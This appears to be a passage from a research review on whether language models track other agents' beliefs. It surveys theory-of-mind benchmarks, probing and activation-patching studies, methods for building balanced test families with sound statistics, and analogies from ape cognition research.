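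Another surface rule could produce the same result, though. A model might tell B whenever something has happened to the container in B's absence. This rule works when the contents have changed once, but fails when someone has put the original object back, as some of the extra changes involve. Accuracy would then drop because the rule fails in those scenarios, without the model tracking B's belief at all. Ackerman calls the result suggestive, which seems right. A stronger test would use scenarios with more changes of belief in which this rule still gave the correct answer.

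### Knowing that one doesn't know

The last column of the table above shows the most consistent failure. In one scenario, C puts an apple in the box and the player leaves while the others stay inside. The player will have to say what is in the box. Ackerman counts asking B as the correct action, because somebody may have changed the contents. Without written reasoning, GPT-5 chose to pass instead of asking, and no model did notably better than chance on these scenarios. Newer models did no better than older ones.

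However, passing is not obviously a mistake. Asking uses up half a point but secures one, for a net gain of 0.5. Passing gains a full point if the apple is still there. A player should therefore pass if they think it more likely than not that nobody has touched the box, and there is no mention in the story of anyone touching it.

Two other results suggest that the models' problem goes beyond this calculation. Six models were right only 61.5% of the time on average when asked simply whether they knew for certain what the container held, with no points at stake, and GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 52.5%. Six of the seven capable models chose correctly every time when the list of beliefs stated that things can happen while the player is out of the room, even though asking still carried a half-point penalty. That statement is a strong hint, but the result shows that the penalty alone did not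 stop them from asking.

Several recent models reached the human level on this task when they could reason first. GPT-5, for example, reasoned that the others had stayed in the room and might have moved things, and chose to ask. Models that referred to themselves as "I" in their reasoning tended to do better than those that wrote "you", which may mean that treating the player as oneself helps. But adding more changes of belief hurt reasoning models only when they had to model others, not on this task. Ackerman takes that as a sign that they may solve this task without tracking mental states.

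Players could also lie. Lying to an opponent who has a true belief can lose the other team a point, but lying to one who is already wrong is a waste. Without written reasoning, the seven capable models acted correctly in only 15% of the scenarios that tested this. Reasoning models did much better, though the newest versions from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lied less than their predecessors. Ackerman suggests that developers may have trained them to be more honest, so a low score on these scenarios may partly reflect a reluctance to lie.

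### Working together in a simulated house

*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu et al., 2026) tested seven leading models, including GPT-5.4, on household tasks that several agents must complete together. Each agent has private information and may be confined to certain rooms or limited to a few messages, so it has to work out what its partners need to know. Afterwards, the researchers asked the agents about each other's knowledge, such as what state a partner thought the fridge was in. They made one set of tasks harder by giving the task-writing program more examples of tasks that models had failed. The table shows the average single-attempt success rates for four of the models.

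| Model | Standard tasks completed | Standard belief questions | Hard tasks completed | Hard belief questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 39.2% | 27.5% | 6.7% | 63.3% |
| Gemini Flash | 42.5% | 27.5% | 4.2% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 3.3% | 44.2% |
| o3 | 12.5% | 34.2% | 5.0% | 52.5% |

Juneja and colleagues emphasise that no model completed any hard task in all three of its attempts, while the models averaged 45% on the belief questions. This exaggerates the gap, because it compares success in all three attempts with an average over single attempts. When all three attempts had to be correct, GPT-5.4 answered the belief questions correctly for 15% of the hard tasks. The choice of hard tasks also favours this result, because the researchers modelled them on earlier failures to act, so models are likely to act badly on them.

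The standard tasks were also written partly from examples of failure, but on these tasks the models were not generally better at naming beliefs than at acting on them. o3 was better at answering the questions than at completing the tasks, GPT-5.4 did equally well at both, and the two Gemini models were better at completing the tasks. The percentages are consistent with each set having only 40 tasks, so small differences probably mean little.

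The failures seem to involve what partners know. Before accepting a task, Juneja and colleagues checked that agents could complete it when they all had the private information, which rules out tasks that were physically too difficult. They then read a sample of failed attempts and traced 93% of them to coordination problems, such as an agent withholding something its partner needed or sending its few messages to the wrong partner.

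## What a model's internal activations show

OLMo 2 13B usually completes "David thinks the wine is in the" with "garage", even when David has watched Marta move the wine to the fridge. The model may have no record of what David believes, or it may have a record that the word "thinks" outweighs. Either would produce the same wrong answer, so it's hard to tell from test scores which is true. Ackerman's finding that extra changes of belief made models less accurate is some evidence of a record, but a rule about the container could also explain it. With open-weight models, researchers can look for a record directly in the activations.

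### Reading information out and changing it

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read one piece of information from a model's activations, such as whether a statement matches what a character believes. If the probe also works on new stories, the activations contain that information. Even then, the information may be a by-product of other processing and have no effect on the model's answer.

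A probe may also succeed by memorising which label goes with which word, as *Measuring Memorization Effect in Word-Level Neural Networks Probing* (2020) points out. One safeguard is a control task, in which researchers train the probe on arbitrary labels. If it learns those about as well as the real ones, its success is weak evidence about the model.

In an intervention, researchers change the activations and check whether the answer changes as predicted. Subtracting the think vector changed answers, but it remained unclear what the vector represented.

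A model should count as representing a character's belief only if the belief can be read from its activations, its answers depend on those activations, and both hold in new kinds of story. Testing on new kinds of story is necessary because beliefs and wording go together in any set of similar stories. If a character is mistaken exactly when the text says she "does not see" something, a probe could be detecting that phrase instead of her belief. *Are language models rational?* (2024) applies a similar standard to a model's own beliefs, arguing that carrying information about the world is not enough for believing anything.

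### Probing for a character's point of view

In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, an early probing study, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) used stories from BigToM. In one, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor either sees the swap or doesn't. They gave Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, the story followed by a statement about what the pitcher contains. They then trained probes on the activations at the last token to predict whether the statement fits the facts and whether it fits Noor's belief.

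| Does Noor see the swap? | Statement | Fits the facts | Fits Noor's belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Almond milk | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | Oat milk | No | No |
| No | Almond milk | Yes | No |
| No | Oat milk | No | Yes |

Zhu and colleagues trained a separate probe for each attention head, a component that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. The best probe for the facts was 97.8% accurate. For Noor's belief, most probes did no better than guessing, and the best averaged 78.3% accuracy over 100 random splits of the data.

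The researchers report no control task with arbitrary labels, but their design partly protects against memorising. Each statement fits Noor's belief in one version of the story but not the other, so a probe that had just learned to associate "oat milk" with "yes" would be right only half the time.

However, a head could also score fairly high by recording whether the statement fits the facts and, separately, whether Noor saw the swap, without ever combining the two. The probes are linear, meaning they add up weighted numbers and compare the total with a threshold. From these two separate pieces of information, a linear probe can get at most three of the four rows in the table right, or 75%. The ten best heads all beat 75%, the baseline that Zhu and colleagues chose for their statistical test, but by less than four points. This is weak evidence that Mistral combines the facts with what Noor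 saw.

When a character, like Noor, had missed the swap, the probe on the best head identified the character's belief correctly 76% of the time. The model itself, when asked to choose between two options, was right only 33% of the time. We would expect this gap if the model had some record of the belief but mostly didn't use it to answer. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because the probe, unlike the model, had been trained on correct answers.

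### Steering towards the character's view

Each probe also gives a direction in the activations, and the researchers could shift the activations along it while the model answered. The table gives Mistral's accuracy on questions about belief.

| Direction of the push | Character sees the change | Character misses it | Both versions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| Random | 97% | 33% | 32% |
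| Towards "fits the character's belief" | 96% | 30% | 29% |
| Away from "fits the facts" | 84% | 49% | 41% |
| Towards "fits the belief but not the facts" | 85% | 66% | 58% |

The direction for the character's belief did nothing useful. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the model's much stronger signal about the facts overpowered it.

The successful direction came from a different probe, which sorted cases into the four rows of the earlier table, and it points towards the last row. Each row is a different combination of the two separate facts, so a probe can sort the cases using only those facts. The direction may therefore represent little more than "this isn't true, and she didn't see". Pushing the model in that direction could simply make it favour whichever answer doesn't match reality.

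The scores fit that explanation. Before the push, Mistral's odds of naming the real state were about nine times as high when the character had seen the change as when she had missed it. Afterwards they were about eleven times as high, counting invalid answers as errors. The push made the model less inclined to report the facts in both versions but hardly changed how well it told the two versions apart. It still raised the strict score from 31% to 58%, because the model had been so strongly inclined to report the facts. In DeepSeek's 7B chat model, accuracy on the false-belief version rose from 47% to 74%, but the share of pairs with both versions right rose only from 37% to 38%.

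The direction did carry over to other material. Without new training, it raised Mistral's accuracy on ToMi's false-belief questions from 63.8% to 71.0% and left scores on tests of general knowledge and grammar almost unchanged. But a direction that pushed the model away from the facts in general would also help with these false-belief questions.

### How a model looks back for the answer

*Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) went further and traced the steps a model takes to reach its answer. In one of the paper's stories, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The model has to say what one of them believes is in a given container, or answer "unknown" if that person can't know.

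The main experiments used Llama 3 70B, which has 80 layers. In its early and middle layers, the model marks each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind, using what Prakash and colleagues call ordering IDs. Suppose the model is asked what Carla believes the cup contains. Carla is the second character, the cup is the second container and coffee is the second drink.

At the word "coffee", the model then stores copies of the marks for Carla and the cup next to the mark for the drink. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, the model copies their marks to the last token of the prompt. Attention heads then find where the same two marks are stored in the story and retrieve the mark beside them, "second drink".

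At this point the last token holds only "second drink", not "coffee". Another lookback finds the second drink in the story and retrieves the word "coffee".

To test this account, the researchers ran the model on pairs of related prompts and replaced activations in one run with those from the other. Each experiment used 80 pairs.

| Activations swapped in | Layers where it worked | Change in the answer |
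|---|---|---|
| Last token, from a story whose answer is "tea" | After 56 | Coffee to tea |
| The same token, at an earlier stage | 34–52 | Coffee to beer |
| The two drinks, from the same story with its sentences in reverse order | 33–38 | Coffee to beer |
| Characters and containers, with the drinks held fixed | 20–34 | Coffee to beer |

The second row is the most convincing because "beer" was the right answer to neither prompt. In the story about tea, the right answer was the first drink mentioned. If the last token had already contained the word "tea", the swap should have produced "tea". The last token evidently contained "first drink" instead, and the model then retrieved the first drink in the original story. Random disruption is unlikely to produce that answer so consistently.

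As a check on the result in the last row, the researchers let the model recompute the drinks' activations after the swap, and the answer no longer flipped. The account predicts this, because both copies of each mark then change together and still match.

These marks record position, but the model uses position only to label things and can retrieve whichever drink answers the question. It is therefore not following a surface rule such as "answer with the first place mentioned".

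### How visibility enters

The mechanism described so far has little to do with belief in particular. It tracks who put what where, and the same steps could presumably answer "What did Carla put in the cup?" Belief matters more in the versions that state who can watch whom. In those, Bob should believe that the cup contains coffee if he can observe Carla's actions, and the answer is "unknown" if he can't.

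Prakash and colleagues swapped activations between stories where one character could observe the other and stories where that character couldn't. Replacing the activations at the sentence about who can observe whom changed the model's answer from "unknown" to the drink, but only up to layer 23. Replacing the activations at the question and answer had the same effect only after layer 31. Between those layers, the answer changed only when both sets were replaced.

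This gap suggests another lookback. The model seems to give the visibility sentence its own marker, keep one copy there, and pass another to the question. If only one copy changes, the two no longer match. Between layers 24 and 31, the model matches the copies and retrieves something about the person being watched, probably that person's ordering ID. Exactly what it retrieves is less certain than the rest, because a story with two characters leaves several possibilities open.

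The same pattern appeared in Llama 3.1 405B and in Qwen2.5 14B, a much smaller model from another family. Prakash and colleagues chose these three models because they answered correctly at least 88% of the time both with and without visibility sentences. Many other models did much worse. The instruction-trained Llama 3.1 8B, for example, scored 72% without visibility sentences and 31% with them.

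In the main set of stories, Bob and Carla each either know what is in a container or know nothing about it, so the model never has to attribute a false belief to anyone. The prompt also states the rule that characters form beliefs only about what they do or can observe. A model that applies this rule step by step is doing more than matching words, but it may not have worked out for itself how seeing leads to believing.

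Prakash and colleagues also ran a smaller set of experiments on BigToM, where characters like Noor can be wrong. Swapping activations between true-belief and false-belief stories at roughly the same layers as before made Llama 3 70B give the opposite answer. However, the directions that carried the information differed significantly between the two sets of stories. The model seems to have used the same procedure but stored the results in a different form, so a probe trained on one set might well fail on the other. The researchers call this evidence preliminary.

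Adding one more character, container and drink also led to errors. All three models still solved the version without visibility sentences, but none consistently solved the version with them, so their procedure seems to work only in a limited range of cases.

The experiments also used only items that the model had answered correctly, which is sensible for studying how a model succeeds but can't show what happens when it fails. Their stories state that the containers are opaque and who can watch whom. Ullman's altered stories leave the reader to infer these details or change the character's belief by other means, such as a phone call, so they may never trigger the visibility lookback.

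### Damaging a few parameters

Swapping activations tests one step of a computation. A cruder approach is to damage the model and see which abilities it loses. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025) did this in *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*. They estimated how much a small change to each parameter would worsen a model's answers to false-belief stories like Kosinski's, selected the most sensitive parameters, and left out any that also mattered for predicting ordinary text. They then overwrote the selected parameters with an average value.

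Wu and colleagues overwrote at most 0.005% of the parameters in any matrix, but the models' scores fell noticeably. Llama 3 8B's average over Kosinski's eight kinds of story dropped from 62% to 49%, and its score on false-belief contents stories dropped from 66% to 32%. Overwriting the same number of random parameters made almost no difference. The team tried overwriting many different numbers of parameters and reported the one that lowered each model's scores most, so these figures somewhat overstate the effect.

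The damaged models also got worse at repeating a text word for word, and most got worse at MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The results therefore don't show that these parameters store the ability to track beliefs. The largest changes were in the matrices that attention uses to match tokens, and these changes affected how models encode the distance between tokens. Jamba, a model that doesn't encode position in this way, scored slightly higher after the damage.

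If models depend on lookbacks, damaging the matching between tokens should hurt their answers about almost anything in a text, including beliefs. Worse answers on false-belief stories therefore wouldn't show that this matching is theory of mind.

The individual scores also fit poorly with the loss of a belief tracker. After the damage, the instruction-trained Llama 3 8B's score rose from 87.5% to 96% on the false-belief contents story, but fell from 41% to 17% on the control in which the character has looked inside. A model that repeated the label more often would show this pattern. In five of the 14 models that encode position in the usual way, one of these two scores rose while the other fell.

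### Neurons for social reasoning

Even if no parameters are reserved for beliefs, a model might have separate components for social reasoning. Brain imaging studies suggest that people use different networks for language, formal reasoning, the physical world and other minds. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, looked for the same division in six open models with 24 to 123 billion parameters.

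The researchers used 46 tasks, each made up of paired items with different right answers. For each task, they compared the model's activations on the two versions and selected the 0.1% of neurons that they estimated contributed most to the change in its answer. Two tasks from the same area shared 12.9% of these neurons on average, compared with 3.0% for tasks from different areas. When the researchers switched a task's neurons to their values for the other version of an item, accuracy fell by 25.9 points on other tasks in the same area and by 2.5 points on tasks in other areas.

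The evidence is weakest for social reasoning, where the drops were 7.9 points within the area and 2.0 outside it. The difference was not statistically significant across the six models. The nine social tasks also vary in subject. Only one is about a belief, and most are about emotions, social roles, goals or norms.

In that task, Ali is in a bakery and sees a candle either inside or outside. The model must answer whether Ali believes or doubts that the candle is in the bakery. Changing "inside" to "outside" flips the right answer, so a model can't pass by always answering the same way. But it could pass by pairing "inside" with "believes" and "outside" with "doubts". It could also answer from where the candle actually is, because Ali is never mistaken. The neurons that Han and colleagues found for this task could be tracking Ali's belief or carrying out either of these shortcuts.

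Several of the other social tasks also change a single word, such as whether Ali won or lost a competition, while some replace the whole scenario. Han and colleagues checked that similar vocabulary couldn't fully explain the overlap between tasks. This supports their claim that different parts of a model handle different kinds of task, but neurons dedicated to social questions could still implement surface rules.

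### Which results amount to a represented belief

None of the four studies clearly meets all three requirements.

| Study | Readable | Used for the answer | Carries over to new kinds of story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Weakly | Unclear, since the push that worked may only have discouraged factual answers | Partly, to ToMi |
| Prakash and colleagues | Yes, for who knows what | Yes, in items answered correctly | Preliminary, with different directions in BigToM |
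| Wu and colleagues | Not tested | Yes, but for much besides belief | Not tested |
| Han and colleagues | Not separated from the facts | Weakly, for social tasks as a group | Not tested for belief |

Prakash and colleagues come closest. Their results make it hard to argue that the three models they studied only ever match a story's wording to a familiar answer. The results also suggest a middle position on the wine story. A model may have a working procedure for inferring that a character knows something when the story says they "can observe" it, but not apply that procedure when the story conveys the same thing in other words.

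All the models in these studies date from March 2025 or earlier. None of the studies examined a model while it was getting one of Ullman's altered stories wrong. A future study could train a probe on stories in which characters see or miss a change, then apply it without retraining to the story in which a friend tells Sam that the bag holds popcorn. If the probe indicated "popcorn" while the model answered "chocolate", the model would have a representation of Sam's belief that it failed to use. Strengthening that representation should then change the answer to "popcorn", but leave it at "chocolate" in the original story, where Sam is mistaken about what the bag holds.

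If the probe also read "chocolate", the result would be harder to interpret. The model might have no record of Sam's belief, or it might store beliefs that come from a friend differently from those that come from seeing, as Llama 3 70B seems to do across two sets of stories. A new probe trained on stories about being told things could help distinguish between these explanations.

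## How to build a test that tells a surface rule from a model of beliefs

Most people who test a language model can't examine its activations, because the developers of the leading models don't release the parameters. They have only the model's answers to work from, and those are informative only if a belief tracker and a surface rule would answer differently. A workable procedure is to list the rules that could produce the right answers, write versions of a story that make those rules fail, balance the answers, check for contamination, find out how people respond, and only then test and score the model.

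### Six versions of one story

The rules come first because they determine which versions of the story are worth writing. When an object moves in a story, a model might always answer with the first place mentioned or the place where the object is now. It might also answer with the first place if anyone left the room and the last place otherwise. Earlier research suggests other possible rules, such as one based on the effect of "thinks" that Trott and colleagues found with their 192 passages. An automated audit like Zhong and colleagues' may find more.

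The story about Ines and her bus pass can serve as an example once we fix one flaw. In the original, her father leaves the pass on an open shelf, where she might notice it as she walks in. In the corrected version, he moves it from the desk drawer to a wooden box and closes the lid. The question is where Ines will look first.

| Version | From her belief | First place | Where the object is | First place if anyone left, otherwise last place |
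|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines is in the garden during the move | drawer | drawer (right) | box (wrong) | drawer (right) |
| Ines stays in the room and watches | box | drawer (wrong) | box (right) | box (right) |
| Her father phones her in the garden to say where the pass is now, and she believes him | box | drawer (wrong) | box (right) | drawer (wrong) |
| The box is clear plastic, and Ines looks at it when she comes back | box | drawer (wrong) | box (right) | drawer (wrong) |
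| Ines is in the garden, and the question is where her father will look | box | drawer (wrong) | box (right) | drawer (wrong) |
| Ines is in the garden, and a neighbour's dog is barking | drawer | drawer (right) | box (wrong) | drawer (right) |
| Versions right | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 3 of 6 |

For the fifth version, the first column gives the father's belief. The fourth version says that Ines looks at the box but not that she recognizes the pass, because Pi and colleagues' experiments with SCALPEL suggest that mentioning the recognition gives away much of the answer.

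The averages are misleading. Naming the object's real location scores 67%, the highest of the three rules, even though it uses no information about Ines. It scores that high only because four of the six right answers are the box. The third rule scores 50%, but it would score 100% on a test with only the first, second and last versions, and many published tests contain little more than those three.

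An average also doesn't show whether a model follows a surface rule or tracks beliefs only some of the time. A model that tracked beliefs perfectly in a third of its stories and guessed in the rest would average 67% too.

### Balancing the answers

To balance the six versions, the test should repeat each one with the drawer and the box exchanged, as Kosinski did with his stories. It also needs more versions in which the character is mistaken, because even with the exchange, the object's real location would be the right answer in two-thirds of the stories.

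| Added version | Right answer | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Her father phones about dinner and doesn't mention the pass | drawer | Catches a model that answers "box" whenever there is a phone call |
| The box is clear plastic, but a coat covers it | drawer | Catches a model that answers "box" whenever something is transparent |
| The question is about her brother, who saw her put the pass away and then went out with her | drawer | Catches a model that answers "box" whenever the question is about someone else |
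| Ines watches the move, goes out to the garden and comes back | box | Catches perceptual access reasoning |

The ten versions now have five answers of each kind, so both constant rules score 50%. The rule "first place if anyone left" scores 60%, so balancing the answers doesn't remove the advantage of every rule.

Perceptual access reasoning does much better, giving the correct answer in eight of the ten versions, or nine if a phone call counts as seeing. A respondent with no concept of belief could therefore score 90% by using this rule. Only the last version added is sure to expose such a respondent, and a test writer would be unlikely to think of that version without having the rule on the list.

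### Checking the stories before the model sees them

The stories also need to be tested on people. In *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models*, Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues (2023) did this for BigToM, the source of the story about Noor and the oat milk. GPT-4 wrote one sentence for each part of 200 scenarios, including what the character wants, what she believes, what changes and whether she notices. The researchers combined these sentences into 25 versions of each scenario. In one control version of Noor's story, a musician starts playing and nobody swaps the milk.

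Someone has to check every item in a test, because good average ratings can hide individual faults. For ease of understanding and clarity of the right answer, people recruited online rated BigToM's stories above those in an earlier crowd-sourced test and about as highly as stories written by experts. *Jev-ToM* (Chung, Chan and colleagues, 2026) still had to drop 50 of the 1,250 BigToM questions it had collected, because the stories left out an event that the recorded answer depended on.

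It is best to drop or rewrite ambiguous stories before testing any model, because a researcher who waits until afterwards may be tempted to examine only the stories that gave an unwelcome result.

Each person should normally read just one version of a story, since anyone who reads all ten will notice what is changing. But the researcher then knows only how often people get each version right, not how often one person would get them all right. If people are 95% accurate on each of the six original versions, between 70% and 95% of them would get all six right, and about 74% would if their errors were independent. The researcher could measure this directly by having some people answer complete sets, ideally with unrelated stories between the versions.

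The safest way to avoid contamination is to write new stories, as de Haan and colleagues did for Ullman's alterations. Running the published stories as well helps, because a model that does well only on those has probably seen them. If a model's developers have released its training data, researchers can search the data for the stories. Otherwise they can give the model the first part of a story and check whether it continues word for word, as Fascendini and colleagues did with riddles. None of these methods detects a model that has learned the general plot from other stories, so the altered versions are still necessary.

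### Scoring whole families

Under strict scoring, a model passes a family, meaning all the versions of one story, only if it answers every version correctly. All three rules in the first table then score zero. A model that guesses at random between the two answers passes all six versions about once in 64 attempts and all ten about once in 1,024. Balance matters here too, because a model that guesses "box" two-thirds of the time passes the six unbalanced versions about once in 46 attempts.

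Strict scoring heavily penalizes occasional errors. A belief tracker that is right 95% of the time on each version passes 74% of families with six versions and only 60% of those with ten. A strict score is hard to interpret without the number of versions and a human score on the same families. Testers should also report accuracy on each version, since a model that fails only the version with the clear plastic box needs a different explanation from one that fails at random.

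Averaging scores over different kinds of question can even reverse a ranking. Chung and colleagues compared Jev, a model that returns a choice with probabilities instead of text, with GPT-3.5 on nine theory-of-mind tests. Jev led by 73.2% to 71.6% on all questions, but GPT-3.5 led by 70.9% to 69.1% when the tests' control questions were excluded.

The pattern of a model's errors may show which rule it is following, which a strict score of zero does not. For each rule on the list, the researcher marks the versions where the rule and a belief tracker would give different answers, then checks whether the model's errors are on those versions. Suppose a model gets the phone call, the clear box and the father's belief wrong but the other three versions right, exactly as "first place if anyone left" predicts. If a follower of that rule and a belief tracker would each slip 5% of the time, the rule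 follower is 19³, or about 6,900, times as likely to produce this pattern.

As with a single failure, the evidence is much weaker if the versions are hard for other reasons. If a belief tracker would fail each of the three versions half the time, a model using the surface rule is only about seven times as likely as a belief tracker to produce the pattern.

If a test offers only two places, every wrong answer is one that some simple rule would give. Adding an empty third container makes errors more informative, because a guessing model will sometimes choose it and none of the three rules leads to it.

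The direction of the errors also matters. Kim and colleagues asked models to list who in a conversation knew a fact. When the models reasoned step by step, they were less likely to include people who didn't know it, but most were more likely to leave out people who did. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from a stronger tendency to leave people out.

### Counting families instead of questions

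Ten versions of the story about Ines share characters, objects and wording, so a model that gets one wrong may well get the others wrong too. Because the versions aren't independent pieces of evidence, the effective sample size for generalizing to new stories is closer to the number of story families than to the number of versions.

Chung and colleagues counted 11,117 questions but only 2,268 families in their collection, and some of the tests in it have many more questions per family. The 1,805 questions from FANToM come from 64 families, and the 1,200 from BigToM come from 50.

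A standard formula shows how much this matters. If *N* answers come in families of *m*, and answers within a family have a correlation of *ρ*, the effective sample size is

*N* / [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*].

BigToM has 24 questions per family in this collection. If the correlation within families, *ρ*, is 0.3, its 1,200 questions give about as much information as 152 independent ones. For a model that scores 80%, the margin of error is then about 6 percentage points either way, instead of the 2 it would be if all the questions were independent. Researchers who don't want to estimate *ρ* can resample whole families many times and see how much the score varies.

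The number of families also limits what a perfect score can show. Suppose a model passes all 60 families in a test. If it would fail a share *p* of all such families, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)⁶⁰, which is below 5% when *p* is above 4.9%. So, at 95% confidence, the model's failure rate is below about 5%. Passing all of ten families only shows that the rate is below 26%, and lowering the limit to 1% takes about 300 families. One failure in 60 raises the limit from 5% to about 8%.

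The calculation assumes that the 60 families are independent and typical of the stories the test is meant to cover. If they all came from one template, with only the names and containers changed, they could share a flaw that lets the same rule succeed. The assumption would be more plausible if several people wrote the families from different starting points.

### Rules that nobody has listed

The procedure can exclude only the rules that someone has thought of. Researchers who study apes faced a more serious form of this problem, because critics argued that no experiment excluded every rule.

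*On Deflationary Accounts of Human Action Understanding* describes a well-known experiment in which a low-ranking chimpanzee competes with a dominant one for food. The low-ranking chimpanzee prefers food that its rival did not see being hidden, so it seems to know what the rival has seen. The psychologist Daniel Povinelli objected that a rule about behaviour predicts the same choice. The chimpanzee may simply avoid food that a dominant animal was facing when someone put the food there.

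The objection is hard to answer because a chimpanzee can work out what a rival saw only from cues such as where the rival was and which way it faced. A rule that links those cues directly to a choice will always predict the same result as a rule with the intermediate step "it saw the food". Repeating the experiment with more animals would not distinguish the two rules, just as adding more ordinary false-belief stories doesn't distinguish them in language models.

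In 1998, Cecilia Heyes proposed a way to rule out a learned surface rule. An ape first tries on two pairs of goggles, one with red rims and one with blue, that otherwise look the same from the outside. It can see through only one pair. Two people then wear one pair each while someone hides food, and the ape chooses whose advice to follow. Before the test, the ape had never watched anyone behave in either pair, so it can't have learned a rule about how people in red or blue rims act. To choose well, it has to use its own experience with the goggles to work out which person could see.

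Fumihiro Kano and colleagues ran a version with a barrier in 2019. *Apes perform like infants in false-belief tasks* (Bugnyar, 2017) reports earlier work which found that apes look towards the place where a mistaken person will search. Kano's team let some apes discover that an unfamiliar barrier was opaque, and others that they could see through it from close up. All the apes then watched the same kind of film, in which a person stood behind such a barrier while an object moved. The apes that had learned the barrier was opaque tended to look where the person would wrongly expect the object to be, and the others did not. The person's behaviour can't explain the difference, because it was the same for both groups. *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers to infer others' visual access* reports a negative result from a similar study.

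The apes could still have learned something about the barrier other than whether one can see through it, such as that nobody behind it can keep track of things, but that rule is much less plausible than one about which way a rival is facing.

Another chimpanzee study shows why it helps to rerun a test to rule out a newly noticed rule. In *Differing views*, chimpanzees tended to avoid a food stick that looked longer from a competitor's side, as if they knew which one the competitor would take. But the chimpanzees also found that stick more attractive themselves, so they could have assumed that the competitor shared their preference. When the researchers changed the setup to remove that preference, the effect disappeared.

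In a test for a language model, an invented word can serve as the unfamiliar barrier. Training text often connects "transparent" with seeing, but it contains nothing about a material called velline. A story could have two openings. In the first, Ines's brother sits behind a velline screen and counts the cars passing on the other side. In the second, he sits behind it and has to ask what colour the cars are. The rest of the story is the same in both versions. Ines is behind the screen while her father, on the other side, moves the pass from the drawer to the box. She should look in the box after the first opening and in the drawer after the second.

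No cue in the shared part of the story can produce both answers. The model has to learn from one character whether people can see through velline, then apply that to another character. The model has no experience of seeing to draw on, so the test is not fully equivalent to the goggles. The test also requires an extra inference, so a failure would be less informative than a success. A control question about whether people can see through velline would show whether the model had made that inference.

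### Several questions about one belief

Researchers can write versions of a story that differ in how a character comes to believe something, and they can also change the question while keeping the belief the same. *Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors* explains why it is useful to do both. It says that there is no agreed test of whether animals attribute mental states to others, and that the closest is Andrew Whiten's proposal to look for an intervening variable, a single internal state that connects many cues with many responses.

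Suppose there are four ways for Ines to find out where her pass is, and three kinds of question about her: what she believes, where she will look, and whether she would be surprised to find the drawer empty. A system without a record of her belief needs 12 separate rules, one for each combination. A system with such a record needs only seven links, four from the ways of finding out to the record and three from the record to the answers. It should also generalize differently. If it learns a new way for Ines to find out, such as through velline, all three kinds of answer should change together.

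FANToM applies the second half of this idea. In one of its conversations, Kailey goes to get coffee while the others discuss the breed of Linda's dog. Kim and colleagues wrote six types of question about this one piece of information. Two ask what Kailey believes, one with answer options and one without. The other four ask who knows the breed and who could answer a question about it, each once as a list and once as a yes-or-no question about each person. The strictest score gives a model credit only if it answers all six types correctly. Kim and colleagues compared models with people on a slightly easier score, which leaves out the belief question without options.

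In June 2023, GPT-4 scored 86 and 90 out of 100 on the two types of yes-or-no question. But even when it reasoned step by step, it answered every question correctly in only 26.6% of the sets. After fine-tuning on FANToM, Flan-T5-XL, a much smaller model, scored about as well as humans on single question types, but it answered every question correctly in only 53.7% of the sets. When a model succeeds on some questions but fails others that need the same reasoning, Kim and colleagues call this *illusory* theory of mind.

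Computer science students solved 32 sets and got everything right in 87.5% of them, but this figure probably exaggerates the gap between people and models. The students did not answer the yes-or-no questions, because their lists already implied the answers, so they had fewer chances to contradict themselves. Some of the models' inconsistency may also come from the question format, since they denied that informed people knew something more often in yes-or-no questions than in questions that asked for a list.

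Consistent answers across questions don't exclude every surface rule either. A model using the rule that Kailey missed everything could answer all six types of question correctly, and would fail only in a version where someone told her the breed when she came back. A thorough test therefore needs several versions of the story and several questions about each.

### Comparing predictions with inferences

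These checks all require someone to decide what the right answers are. In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) proposed a check that doesn't. If a model has any theory of how beliefs lead to actions, even one that no person would share, the actions it predicts from beliefs should be consistent with the beliefs it infers from actions.

In their main story, Jason stands beside a closed box, with a covered basket about fifty steps away. He thinks each contains apples, oranges or both, and he likes at least one of the two. The researchers told GPT-4o what Jason believes and likes, and asked which container he will open. In separate prompts, they told it which container he opened and asked what he believes, what he likes, or both.

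Bayes' rule connects the two directions. If *a* is the action, *d* is what Jason likes and *b* is a possible belief, then

*P*(*b* | *a*, *d*) = *P*(*a* | *b*, *d*) *P*(*b* | *d*) / Σ *P*(*a* | *b*′, *d*) *P*(*b*′ | *d*),

where the sum runs over all the beliefs he might have. Suppose Jason likes only apples and thinks there are some in the basket. A model gives a 90% probability that he will walk to the basket if he thinks the box holds only oranges, and 10% if he thinks it holds apples. Jason walks to the basket. If the two beliefs were equally likely beforehand, the model should now be 90% confident that he thinks the box holds oranges. If it answers "apples" instead, it has contradicted itself, whatever the truth about Jason.

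*Large Language Models Show No Coherence Across Different Theory of Mind Tasks* (Muchovej, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o's direct inferences did not correlate positively with those calculated from its own predictions. The researchers tested the May 2024 version of the model in November 2024. They also wrote an equivalent story about choosing between a film that starts in 5 minutes and one that starts in 90, for which the correlation was 0.57 for desires but only 0.03 for beliefs.

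These low correlations may partly come from the calculation. The formulas in the 2025 paper in effect treat all of Jason's possible beliefs as equally likely before he acts. But the prompts state what the containers really hold, and a model could reasonably assume that people's beliefs are usually true. Suppose the box holds apples, and the model starts with a 5% probability that Jason thinks it holds oranges. After he walks to the basket, Bayes' rule raises this to 32%, far short of 90%. Asking the model about Jason's beliefs before revealing his action would provide the missing starting probabilities.

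The researchers also used a looser check that doesn't depend on Bayes' rule. They tested whether GPT-4o would predict the original action from the belief or desire it had inferred. With two possible actions, unrelated answers would agree about half the time. A draft by Muchovej and colleagues gives the rates of agreement.

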